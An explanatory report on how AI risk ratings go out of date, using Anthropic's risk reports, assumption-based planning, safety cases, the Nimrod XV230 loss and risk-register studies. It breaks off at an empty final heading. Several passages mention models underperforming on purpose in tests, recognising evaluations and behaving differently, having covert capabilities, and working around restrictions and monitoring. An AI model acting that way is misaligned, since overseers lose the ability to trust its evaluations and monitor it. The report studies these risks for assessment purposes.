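# Keeping AI risk assessments accurate when their assumptions go out of date

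## What a risk rating assumes and how it goes out of date

AI risk assessment means judging how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm, or help someone cause it, and how bad that harm would be. Companies that build the most capable AI models assess them before release and, increasingly, at intervals afterwards. They concentrate on extreme harms, such as an amateur building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help or an AI system corrupting the safety research of the company running it.

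An assessment usually ends in a short rating, such as "very low" or "low". That rating depends on what the model could do on the day it was written, who was using the model, which protections were running, and whether the tests measured what the testers thought they measured. A company that wants to keep relying on the assessment has to record these assumptions and notice when one stops being true. Most of the public evidence about how well this works comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it publishes its assessments in the most detail. If other developers don't mention a practice, that doesn't show whether they follow it.

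### Ratings, registers and safety cases

A risk rating is a stated level of risk for a named harm over a stated period. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer rates the risks of all its models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains four ratings. It rates both the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models and the risk that they would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low". Its rating for novel chemical and biological weapons is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

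Most organisations keep their ratings in a risk register, a list that typically gives each risk a rating, an owner, its controls and a review date. The template in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has twelve fields, including likelihood, impact, an "exposure rating" that combines the two, and a risk owner. It has no field for assumptions, which NIST suggests recording in a separate "risk detail record", together with the date of the next assessment, so that the register stays a summary. This is sensible for executives who have many risks to scan, but it also means they can read the rating without opening the document that explains what it depends on.

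A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's illustrative case, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope includes the assumptions under which the case holds. The illustrative case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case. This is an example of a trigger, a condition written down in advance that requires an assessment to be reopened.

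Only some assumptions need a trigger. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would change the rating. A developer's assumption about how well a model writes poetry isn't load-bearing for the weapons rating, because that rating would stay the same if the model wrote better than expected. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book about a method that began in military planning, calls assumptions "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests most heavily on them and "vulnerable" if events are likely to overturn them. In Dewar's example, a plan for dinner for two depends on the other person being free, but that assumption is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday.

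AI assessments can depend heavily on a single assumption of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to reason or act without leaving visible signs. Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the commentator Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Six kinds of assumption

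The assumptions behind AI risk ratings fall into six kinds. The last example in the table is hypothetical; the others come from Anthropic's February report.

| What the assumption concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's capability | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research. |
| The user population and uses | No major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. |
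| The threat actors (people or groups who might use a model to cause harm) | A non-expert who wants to build a biological weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. |
| Safeguard coverage (the share of a model's use on which a protection is actually running) | The filters against weapons questions block the same content on every cloud service that offers the model. |
| The validity of the tests | If a model had dangerous goals, Anthropic's audit methods would find them. |
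| What other developers' models already make possible | Rival models give the same help to the same people, so one more model adds little danger. |

Capability comes first because, as it rises, a rating depends more on the other five kinds of assumption, several of which are harder to check with a laboratory test. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, judged that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, so arguments from capability tests were enough. It expected that much more capable models might need other arguments. Anthropic's February report uses both types of argument. For its older and weaker models, Anthropic argued that the weapons risk would be small even if a malicious user had full access. For its stronger models it no longer felt able to say this, and relied instead on filters, vetting of users and the difficulty of stealing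 the model.

A rating can go out of date because the user population changes, even if nothing technical does. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the weapons filters. In February, one life sciences company could hold up to 10,000 of these exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and a separate product served US government staff with security clearances. Anthropic expected to grant more over time. Even if each exemption is reasonable, the total can move away from what the rating assumed.

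Anthropic was unusually explicit about its assumption on threat actors. It acknowledged that a non-expert might draw up a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone. It wrote that the filters would still reduce the risk in that case, but that it would be less confident about how much. If readers later learn that short sessions are enough, they will know which part of the argument to reassess.

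A risk rating assumes that the tests behind it accurately measure what a model can do. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists among the unsolved problems how far anyone can rely on capability tests, whether testers are drawing out a model's full ability (elicitation), and whether future models might underperform on purpose. Tests can also become too easy to measure further gains. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of Anthropic's internal research tests, just over the threshold of 0.6. Below that threshold, Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic kept the "very low" rating for automated research, citing among other things a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,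 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was reporting that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from everyone else's, from "absolute" risk, the level across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A marginal rating can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. The model's marginal risk rises if rivals strengthen their filters, because it becomes the easiest one to misuse, and falls if rivals release a more dangerous model, even though the world is then less safe. Anthropic judged that "very low" was right on both measures for automated research and for known weapons, so those ratings depend less on what competitors do.

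### Expired assumptions, false assumptions and changed standards

A company's decision to raise a risk rating from "very low" to "low", or not to, can have three explanations. People easily confuse them because the new document may look much the same in each case.

An assumption behind a risk rating can stop being true. Suppose a developer rates a model in March on the understanding that it cannot run programs by itself, then in June connects it to a tool that lets it do so. The March rating was correct when it was made, so to keep the record honest, the developer should leave it in place, add an end date, note what changed and start a new rating from there. The end date should be the day the tool went live. If nobody noticed the change until September, the developer should record that too, because people relied on an expired rating for three months.

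If an assumption was false from the start, giving the rating an end date would mislead readers, because the rating was never sound. The honest course is to correct the rating, leave the original wording visible beside the correction, and state how long people relied on the old rating. Assessors should also look for harm during that time and check which other ratings relied on the same assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a correction of this kind, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic changed February's "very low" rating to "low" because one set of platforms had lacked the filters.

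It is sometimes unclear whether an assumption has expired or was false from the start. Users often discover, months after a model's release, a way of prompting it that makes it much better at some task, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Whether the original assessment was wrong depends on what the assessors claimed. They were wrong from the start if they wrote that the model could not do the task under any prompting, but if they wrote only that nobody could get it to do the task with the methods of the time, the claim was true and has since expired. Buhl and colleagues address this in their example by including a margin that assumes prompting will improve. Without some such wording, a company can always describe an old mistake as a new development.

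A risk rating can also change because the standard changed, even if the facts and the beliefs about them stay the same. NIST distinguishes risk appetite, the amount and type of risk an organisation will take in pursuit of its aims, from risk tolerance, the narrower limit that puts this into practice. Its example of a tolerance is that email must not go down for more than five minutes during core hours. If management raises the limit to thirty minutes, a service that used to fail can now pass without any improvement. An honest record gives the old and new standards, the date and reason for the change, and the result under both. Without the result under the old standard, a reader cannot tell whether the system became safer or the rule became more lenient. AI developers revise their standards too, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons.

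### An invented example: the filter that did not change

An example with invented figures shows how much one of these assumptions can matter. A developer runs a filter that stops 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, and malicious users make 1,000 attempts. If the filter runs on all of the model's traffic, 10 attempts get through.

Now suppose that the filter is running on only 95% of the traffic, perhaps because an engineer set up a new service and forgot to connect it, and that the attempts are spread evenly. Of the 1,000, 950 reach the filter and 1% of those, or 9.5, get past it. The other 50 meet no filter at all. The total is 59.5, about 60, or six times as many as before. In general the number that get through is

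attempts × (1 − coverage × stop rate),

which here is 1,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99).

In tests, the filter will still stop 99% of the attempts that reach it. Even if the developer raised that to 99.9%, about 51 attempts would still get through, because 50 bypass the filter entirely. The filter's logs would list about 940 blocked requests instead of the previous 990, which a hurried reader could mistake for a fall in attacks.

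It is also optimistic to assume that attempts are spread evenly across traffic, because people who want to misuse a model look for an unguarded way in. If half of the 1,000 attempts went through the uncovered 5% of traffic, 505 would succeed. Measuring coverage as a share of ordinary use can therefore badly understate the exposure to people looking for gaps.

Whether a rise from 10 successes to 60 should change the rating from "very low" to "low" depends on how much harm each success can do and where the developer draws the line between the two ratings. If it should, the original rating depended on an assumption about coverage, which a register entry that reads "filter, 99% effective" leaves out.

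### Upgrades

In the filter example, one assumption fails and the other five hold. An upgrade is often worse, because all six kinds of assumption are partly about the model and a change to it can affect them all. "Upgrade" here means any change to what a deployed system can do, whether through a new model, more training, new tools, or more computation for each answer.

When a developer releases a model that reasons much better and can operate a computer, several assumptions behind the earlier risk rating can go out of date at once. Customers start to give the model longer jobs and check its results less often. Attackers who lacked the skill for some task may no longer need it, so the pool of plausible threat actors grows. The computer tool may carry requests along a route that has no filter. The old tests are now too easy, and the model may be better at recognising them as tests (evaluation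 awareness) and behave differently when it does. If rivals have nothing comparable, the developer can no longer argue that the model adds little to what is already available.

Anthropic described part of this pattern in its April 2026 risk report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found the model significantly more capable than any predecessor, reported that people were using it more autonomously, and judged that its skill at software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. One release had changed capability, use and the strength of the safeguards. Monitoring had improved in the meantime, and Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than before.

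Joint failure matters because assessors often count on one protection to catch what another misses. If tests don't reveal a model's dangerous ability, assessors may still detect the model using it through monitoring. Relying on monitoring in this way is sound if the two protections fail for unrelated reasons. But if a single upgrade makes the model harder both to test and to monitor, monitoring becomes less reliable at the same time as tests become more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

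None of this changes the rating until a person reopens it. NIST describes its register template as a picture of a single point in time. The categories are also coarse, so risk can rise a good deal within "very low", as it did with Mythos Preview, without changing the label. A "very low" rating can also rest on either a strong argument or a weak one. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the "very low" rating that Anthropic had given to automated research in February. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating. The rating could still be correct, but outsiders had to examine the argument behind it to learn how well it was supported.

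Even a careful rating is somewhat old when it is published. Anthropic (2025) released its pilot risk report in October, but the evidence in it ran largely to 20 August. The report of 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. Zvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

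## Planning methods, safety cases and the Nimrod review, 1990s to 2015

Military planners and safety engineers dealt with outdated assumptions long before anyone rated the risks of an AI model. Their methods differ mainly in what people have to do after writing down an assumption.

### Assumption-based planning

In a 1993 report for the US Army, Dewar and three colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, described a method called assumption-based planning. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, a practice that became much harder to defend once the Soviet empire collapsed. Dewar's team instead started from an existing plan and asked what had to stay true for it to work.

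The first of the method's five steps is to list the plan's assumptions. The team defined an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because people who hold an assumption firmly will insist that it is a fact. Some assumptions are stated in the plan, and planners have to infer others from the choices in it. For example, an army that stresses attack over defence presumably believes something about the world that makes attack the better choice. In a draft of the Army's future doctrine, the team found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. One implicit assumption was that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. Looking back at a sample from the list, the team thought that only the implicit assumptions were arguably important.

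In the second step, planners pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. To find out whether an assumption is load-bearing, they suppose it is false and ask whether the plan would have to change much. The Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies, but its doctrine would have worked without them, so that assumption was not load-bearing. Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on the period the plan covers. Every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited period, which is one reason a risk rating needs a stated period. To get experts thinking about what could change, Dewar's team told them to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new purpose, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible.

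The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. A good signpost is hard to misread or fake. The team found signposts for weapons technology fairly easy to choose, since armies demonstrate new weapons before they field them. Political signposts were harder, because planners have to judge how many signs are enough. Sending troops to one conflict hardly shows that the United Nations has replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and the team thought that even seven interventions in a row would leave room for doubt. Someone also has to watch each signpost, and that may not be the planners, since an intelligence agency is better placed than the writers of Army doctrine to follow foreign weapons.

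The last two steps cover actions to take before an assumption fails. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, or occasionally to make it fail if the planners prefer that. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the failure.

Another example in the report is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a platform costing billions of dollars to extract gas from the Troll field off Norway. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay as high as they had been for nearly ten years. This assumption was load-bearing, because the platform might not be profitable at lower prices. It was also vulnerable. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35% of their market open to Soviet gas, and a thaw in relations could end that agreement and let in cheap gas. Shell's planners reasoned that a thaw would need reformers in Moscow, so they identified people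 who might lead a reform, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Shell had hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and by refusing to buy other oil companies while prices were high. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half of what they had cost six months earlier. Shell could do little to shape Soviet politics. Its shaping action was to begin research on a cleaner petrol that it hoped to sell at a premium, which addressed the related threat of a general fall in oil prices.

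No organisation can take every precaution at once, so the report includes a rule for deciding which to take now. An organisation can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to complete the action before the assumption fails, or if the action is quick enough to help after the failure. Otherwise it should act immediately. For example, an AI developer might need three months to build a filter against a new kind of misuse but expect only one month's notice that attackers have learned it. Waiting would leave users without the filter for two months, so the developer should start building before any signpost appears.

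The evidence that assumption-based planning works consists mostly of anecdotes from people who developed or used it. Dewar's team admitted that nothing done in the short term could prove its value. In the later book, Dewar reported that a typical application finds one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that nobody had noticed. In late 2000, for instance, a manufacturer's head of planning was surprised to hear that the company's plans required the economic boom to continue. The market turned down before the company had fully considered the alternatives. Dewar also warned that success can hide an assumption, since a belief that everyone in an organisation accepts becomes very difficult to challenge.

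### Assumptions and defeaters in a safety case

Engineers who write safety cases have to track far more claims than most planners do. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. The documents grew as the systems they covered grew. *Safety Case Development*, a survey of practice in the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries, warned that the volume of detailed analysis could obscure the main argument, particularly because engineers usually wrote the whole case as one linear document.

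Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents a safety case's argument as a diagram. The main claim, or "goal", goes at the top, with smaller claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom. The writer can attach a "context" to any claim, giving the conditions under which to read it, or an "assumption", a statement the writer relies on without supporting it. Both also apply to the claims beneath, so if an assumption fails, the diagram shows which part of the argument to recheck.

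The filter in the previous section's invented example would fit easily into such a diagram. The main claim might be that no more than 20 of every 1,000 harmful requests get through, and the evidence might be a test in which the filter stopped 99% of them. The context would be the current version of the model. "The filter runs on all traffic" would appear beside the claim as an assumption, where readers would easily see it. But the notation doesn't require anyone to check the traffic, so the assumption can stay in the diagram for years after it has become false.

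A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes a similar idea, the "rebuttal", an exception that shows when a claim might not hold. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University classified defeaters by which part of the argument they challenge. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when investigators find that 60 harmful requests in 1,000 got through. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as testers having used requests that were unusually easy to recognise. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim might not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, if some traffic bypasses the filter, the test result can be accurate and the claim still false.

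The same doubt can be written as an assumption or as a defeater. Readers may accept the assumption "the filter runs on all traffic" without checking it, whereas the defeater "some traffic may bypass the filter" gives an engineer something to investigate. Goodenough and colleagues measured confidence by how many of the listed defeaters the assessors had eliminated, so eight out of ten is better than five out of ten. This measure leaves out defeaters that nobody has thought of, so careless assessors can get a perfect score by writing a short list.

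### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and run into a compartment where a very hot air pipe set it alight. The designers had created the danger in three stages, around 1969, 1979 and 1989.

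Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only a year before the accident. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave attributed the failure of their work to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As a result, the search for hazards became a paperwork exercise. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. About half of it came from before the 1989 change to the refuelling equipment, and it included fuel leaks, which people had come to regard as normal because none had yet caused a disaster.

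BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including the fire hazard from the hot pipe (H73). According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately withheld the scale of the unfinished work from its customer at handover meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that the case was ready for approval. QinetiQ's representatives approved it without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action.

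In November 2004, before the project team had finished the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", but few of the people who could have connected it with H73 had any contact with the safety case. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said none of the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. Nobody was monitoring the trend in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures.

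Managers at the ministry were also distracted by years of reorganisation and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20%, which *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the review's chapter on the organisation, describes. The ministry had abolished the post of chief engineer of the air force and stopped full airworthiness audits. It had also removed the senior officer immediately above the project team's leader, and the leader reported feeling "abandoned" at times. In 1998 an official review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The aircraft then flew more, over Iraq and Afghanistan, and stayed in service longer than planned because their replacement was late.

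The "Tolerable" rating for H73 was wrong when the team gave it, because the pipe and the fuel were already in the same compartment. The assumptions about wear, staffing and the retirement date were better founded at first but went out of date. An annual review of the assumptions would probably have caught the new retirement date, but it might easily have missed H73 if the reviewers had compared the documents with one another without inspecting the aircraft.

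Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He said they should be short and that the UK Ministry of Defence should write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, as Feakins and colleagues note, but Haddon-Cave's criticism of safety cases spread. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. The ministry's own guidance now has a separate section on reviewing and approving assumptions.

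### Leveson's indicators

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned assumption-based planning into a routine for systems already in use. Companies often watch general warning signs, such as the number of near misses or the backlog of maintenance. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Leveson argued that the useful signs are specific to each system and should be derived from the assumptions in its hazard analysis. Her method requires engineers to record how and when to check each assumption and what to do if it has failed, and it requires someone to be responsible for each check.

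An earlier book by Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), gives a good example of a checkable assumption. The designers of TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They recorded that they chose this figure because they expected traffic to reach that density by 1990 and not to exceed it for the next 20 years. Anyone with traffic data can check this forecast, and it has an end date.

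For the Nimrod, a few indicators of this kind might have looked as follows. The checks, owners and responses are invented.

| Assumption | Check | Owner | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel rarely leaks near the hot pipe | Leaks per 1,000 flying hours, every quarter | Chief engineer at the base | Inspect the compartment and rate H73 again |
| The hot-air ducts stay intact | Every rupture anywhere in the fleet | Head of the project team | Stop using the duct until engineers have reassessed it |
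| The aircraft retire in 2006 | Every change to the retirement date | Official in charge of the replacement | Reassess all hazards that grow with age |

The second row would have required action in November 2004. It is less certain that anyone would have acted, because the project team was already failing to follow its own safety plan.

Leveson also advised against using estimates of likelihood to decide which assumptions to monitor, since people are bad at judging rare events. She recommended monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life. For example, the Nimrod team's estimate of "improbable" removed the reason to collect the data that might have corrected it. The drawback of Leveson's rule is a longer list. An organisation with hundreds of vulnerable assumptions needs many people to check them, and a budget cut is likely to reduce the checking first.

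### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson's doubts about safety cases went beyond how people maintain them. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and explain away the rest. It recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

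In the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what could make it dangerous. In a 2017 speech, he extended the warning to Goal Structuring Notation, because engineers who put the conclusion at the top of the diagram may let it determine the argument beneath. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

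In a review of Leveson's paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson replied that Leveson's comments on offshore oil and gas were unsubstantiated and did not match published data, for example from the North Sea. Wilkinson also found the paper unbalanced because it gave far more space to Nimrod than to researchers with a different view. One notorious failure can show that a bad safety case is dangerous, but not how common bad ones are or whether the Nimrod would have been safer under another system.

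Other defenders accept most of the criticism and blame poor practice. Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading developer of Goal Structuring Notation, listed seven common traps, including "safety case shelf-ware" that nobody opens again. Kelly thought that a good case needs one person able to build the argument and another able to attack it, and that the attacker was too often missing. Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, also wanted engineers to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe. Despite the criticism, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable".

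Leveson's objection seems right about the incentive, and appointing a critic only partly answers it. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, who approved it without reading it. A critic helps only if the organisation gives them time, access to the system and the power to withhold approval. Neither side has much evidence on how often this happens. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* describes current practice as mixed, with more bad examples than good. Habli, in *Safety Cases*, was still asking which research methods could show whether safety cases meet the needs they are meant for.

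Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the safety cases written for AI models, describe the traditional safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. To keep it accurate for that long, engineers need information from the system while it is in use.

### Safety performance indicators

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicles, proposed using safety performance indicators to supply that information. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measured rate crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. Koopman helped write the idea into UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, and explained it at length in the book *How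 Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022).

Suppose a safety case contains the claim that a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives 5 million kilometres in a month should record at most 50 such passes on average. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about seven. If the fleet records 80, the developer can be confident that the claim is wrong, even though no car has hit anyone. An ordinary performance measure, such as average distance from pedestrians, might have stayed normal all month.

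The most important claims are usually the hardest to test in this way, because they concern rare events. Take the claim that the cars cause no more than one death in 200 million kilometres. If the true rate is *r* deaths per kilometre, the probability of seeing no deaths over a distance *d* is

e^(−*rd*),

which falls to 5% when *d* is about 3/*r*. The fleet would therefore have to drive some 600 million kilometres without a death before its record supported the claim with 95% confidence, and a software update on the way might mean starting again. Developers can learn sooner from claims lower in the argument, about events that happen often enough to count, such as close passes or pedestrians that the cameras detect late. But the main claim then depends on a further assumption, that fewer close passes mean fewer deaths.

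An indicator can also show no problem because the measurement has failed. If a self-driving car counts close passes with the same cameras it uses to steer, the count leaves out any pedestrian the car never detects. The developer therefore needs a second source, such as separate sensors or reports from the public. The logs in the filter example had the same weakness, because they listed only the requests that had reached the filter.

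## Risk registers and changing models, 2020 to 2025

An organisation that uses someone else's AI model is more likely to add the system to its general risk register, alongside fraud, fires and late deliveries, than to write a safety case for it. A manager then reviews the entry on its scheduled date.

### What a register entry leaves out

Project managers often describe a risk in one sentence. The PRINCE2 wiki's *Risk register*, a guide to part of a widely used project-management method, recommends giving the cause, then the event, then the impact. An invented entry for a pharmacy chain that rents a language model to run its customer-service chatbot might look like this:

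> Errors in the model's answers could lead the chatbot to give a customer dangerous advice about a medicine, which could cause serious injury. Likelihood: low. Impact: high. Control: a filter passes questions about medicines to a pharmacist. Owner: head of digital services. Next review: March 2026.

The entry has all the usual fields completed, but a reader can't tell why the likelihood is low. Perhaps few customers ask about medicines, or the filter catches nearly all of their questions, or the model answers them well. In March 2026 the head of digital services could confirm that the filter still exists, change the date to March 2027 and keep the rating, without checking any of these possible reasons.

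Suppose the company had in fact made a rough estimate. The chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a year, 2% of them concern medicines, the filter misses 5% of those, and the model answers 1% of the missed ones dangerously. The expected number of dangerous answers is

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 a year,

and the company calls anything up to three a year "low". A better entry would keep the original sentence and add the assumptions behind the estimate.

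| Assumption | Evidence and date | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 conversations a year concern medicines | 2% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, March 2025 | More than 330 in a month | Customer-service manager |
| The filter catches 95% of them, on the website and in the app | Staff check of 1,000 medicine questions, March 2025 | It misses more than 10% in a monthly check, or the company adds a new way to reach the chatbot | Head of digital services |
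| The model answers 1% of the rest dangerously | Pharmacists' marking of 1,000 test answers, February 2025 | More than 2% in a repeat test, or any change to the model by its supplier | Chief pharmacist |
| The test questions resemble the ones customers ask | Comparison with 200 real questions, February 2025 | Customers start asking about something the test omits | Chief pharmacist |

The last assumption doesn't appear in the calculation, but the 1% figure depends on it.

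Each numerical trigger goes off when a figure roughly doubles. If only one figure doubles, the company can expect two dangerous answers a year, which still rates as "low". But if all three rise by 90%, no trigger goes off and the expected number is 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9, or nearly seven a year. Somebody therefore has to recalculate the total whenever a figure changes, and reopen the rating if the total passes three.

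### Studies of register practice

A more detailed entry is of little use if nobody returns to it. Kutsch, Denyer and colleagues studied 21 information-systems projects in 10 organisations, starting from risks that had led to significant events and tracing what managers had done about them. In 16 of the projects, the manager had stopped following the prescribed risk-management process before carrying out the responses. In most projects, most of the formally identified and assessed risks had no one assigned to them and no treatment. The researchers attributed this to the managers' beliefs about risk management, so calendar reminders might not have changed much. Their method probably overstates the problem, because well-managed risks are less likely to lead to significant events.

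*When to manage risks in IS projects* (Hoermann, Schermann and Krcmar, 2011) found more activity in the risk registers of one software company, covering 111 projects run between 2004 and 2007. Managers saved a new file at each review, and 1,222 of these files were usable, or about 11 per project. For each risk, the manager estimated a probability between 0 and 1 and an impact between 0 and 5, and the researchers multiplied the two to get the "risk exposure". The average exposure for a given type of risk changed as projects went on. For instance, exposure from the customer's financial obligations stayed level for most of a project and rose sharply at the end, while exposure from converting complex data slowly declined.

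These registers were clearly in use, but the results are limited evidence about revision. The company gave managers a checklist of more than 300 questions, and a central risk unit helped with some of the reviews, so its registers may have been unusually well kept. The researchers left out projects with fewer than three reviews, assuming these were still under way, which would also have removed any project whose manager gave up before the third review. After they also dropped incomplete records, 44 projects remained. The averages combine different projects, so they can change from one phase to the next even if no manager revised an entry. The files also had no assessment dates, only a sequence such as "review 3 of 10", so nobody can tell whether a new rating came a week or six months after the facts changed.

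A manager who revises every entry in a risk register can still miss risks that were never on it. *Ex Post Project Risk Assessment* (2022) compares the early registers of 11 large US transport projects with what happened later. On average, more than 35% of the risks identified at the start never occurred, and more than half of the risks emerged only once the work was under way. Teams that kept looking for new risks during the work did better on time and cost, but with only 11 projects it is hard to separate the effect of looking from the effect of the team's general competence.

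The way people write entries can also make them hard to revise. Kok (2026), in a thesis on Dutch public construction, notes that registers are often inconsistent and don't make clear which response addresses which cause. If a cause disappears or gets worse, the manager has to guess which response to reconsider. *RiskMIS* (2026), a paper on risk-management software, says researchers have focused on categorising and ranking risks and paid limited attention to the register itself.

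None of these studies is about AI. No published study appears to follow the entries in AI risk registers over time, so nobody knows how often organisations revise them or how long an expired rating typically stays in use. AI entries probably need more frequent revision than entries about a bridge, since a supplier can replace a model overnight. This is a reason to worry that organisations neglect their AI entries, but it does not show that they do.

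### Instacart, March 2020

A model can also become unreliable without being changed. In early 2020 the American grocery-delivery company Instacart was using machine learning to predict whether a product would be in stock at a particular shop. Engineers trained the model on several weeks of delivery workers' records of which items they had found. As Vanian reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese in mid-March, and the company's measure of accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. If that measure is the share of correct predictions, errors rose more than fivefold, from 7 to 39 in every 100 predictions. Instacart later recalled that the service also had more customers than before.

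The model depended on the assumption that the next few days of shopping would resemble the past few weeks. This was implicit in the choice of training data, so no one had to write it down. Instacart's engineers responded by training on no more than ten days of data, updating the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusting the model's settings. By June accuracy had recovered to about 85%, but the model still made twice as many errors as before the pandemic. Using a shorter period made the assumption more likely to hold but didn't remove it, and it left less data for training.

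According to Vanian, the fall in accuracy alerted the engineers. Brecker, Lins and colleagues suggest in *AI Impermanence* (2025) that Instacart noticed too late, but Vanian gives no date for the alert, so this is hard to judge. Instacart at least had quick feedback, since a delivery worker finds out within hours whether an item is on the shelf. Brecker and colleagues also describe the property company Zillow, whose algorithm overestimated the value of the houses it was buying because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market. Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. Reselling a house takes far longer than checking a shelf, so a company can buy many more houses before it learns that its estimates are wrong. A company may get no feedback on a rare and severe harm, such as a chatbot's help with a weapon, until the harm occurs.

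### What standards and regulators ask for

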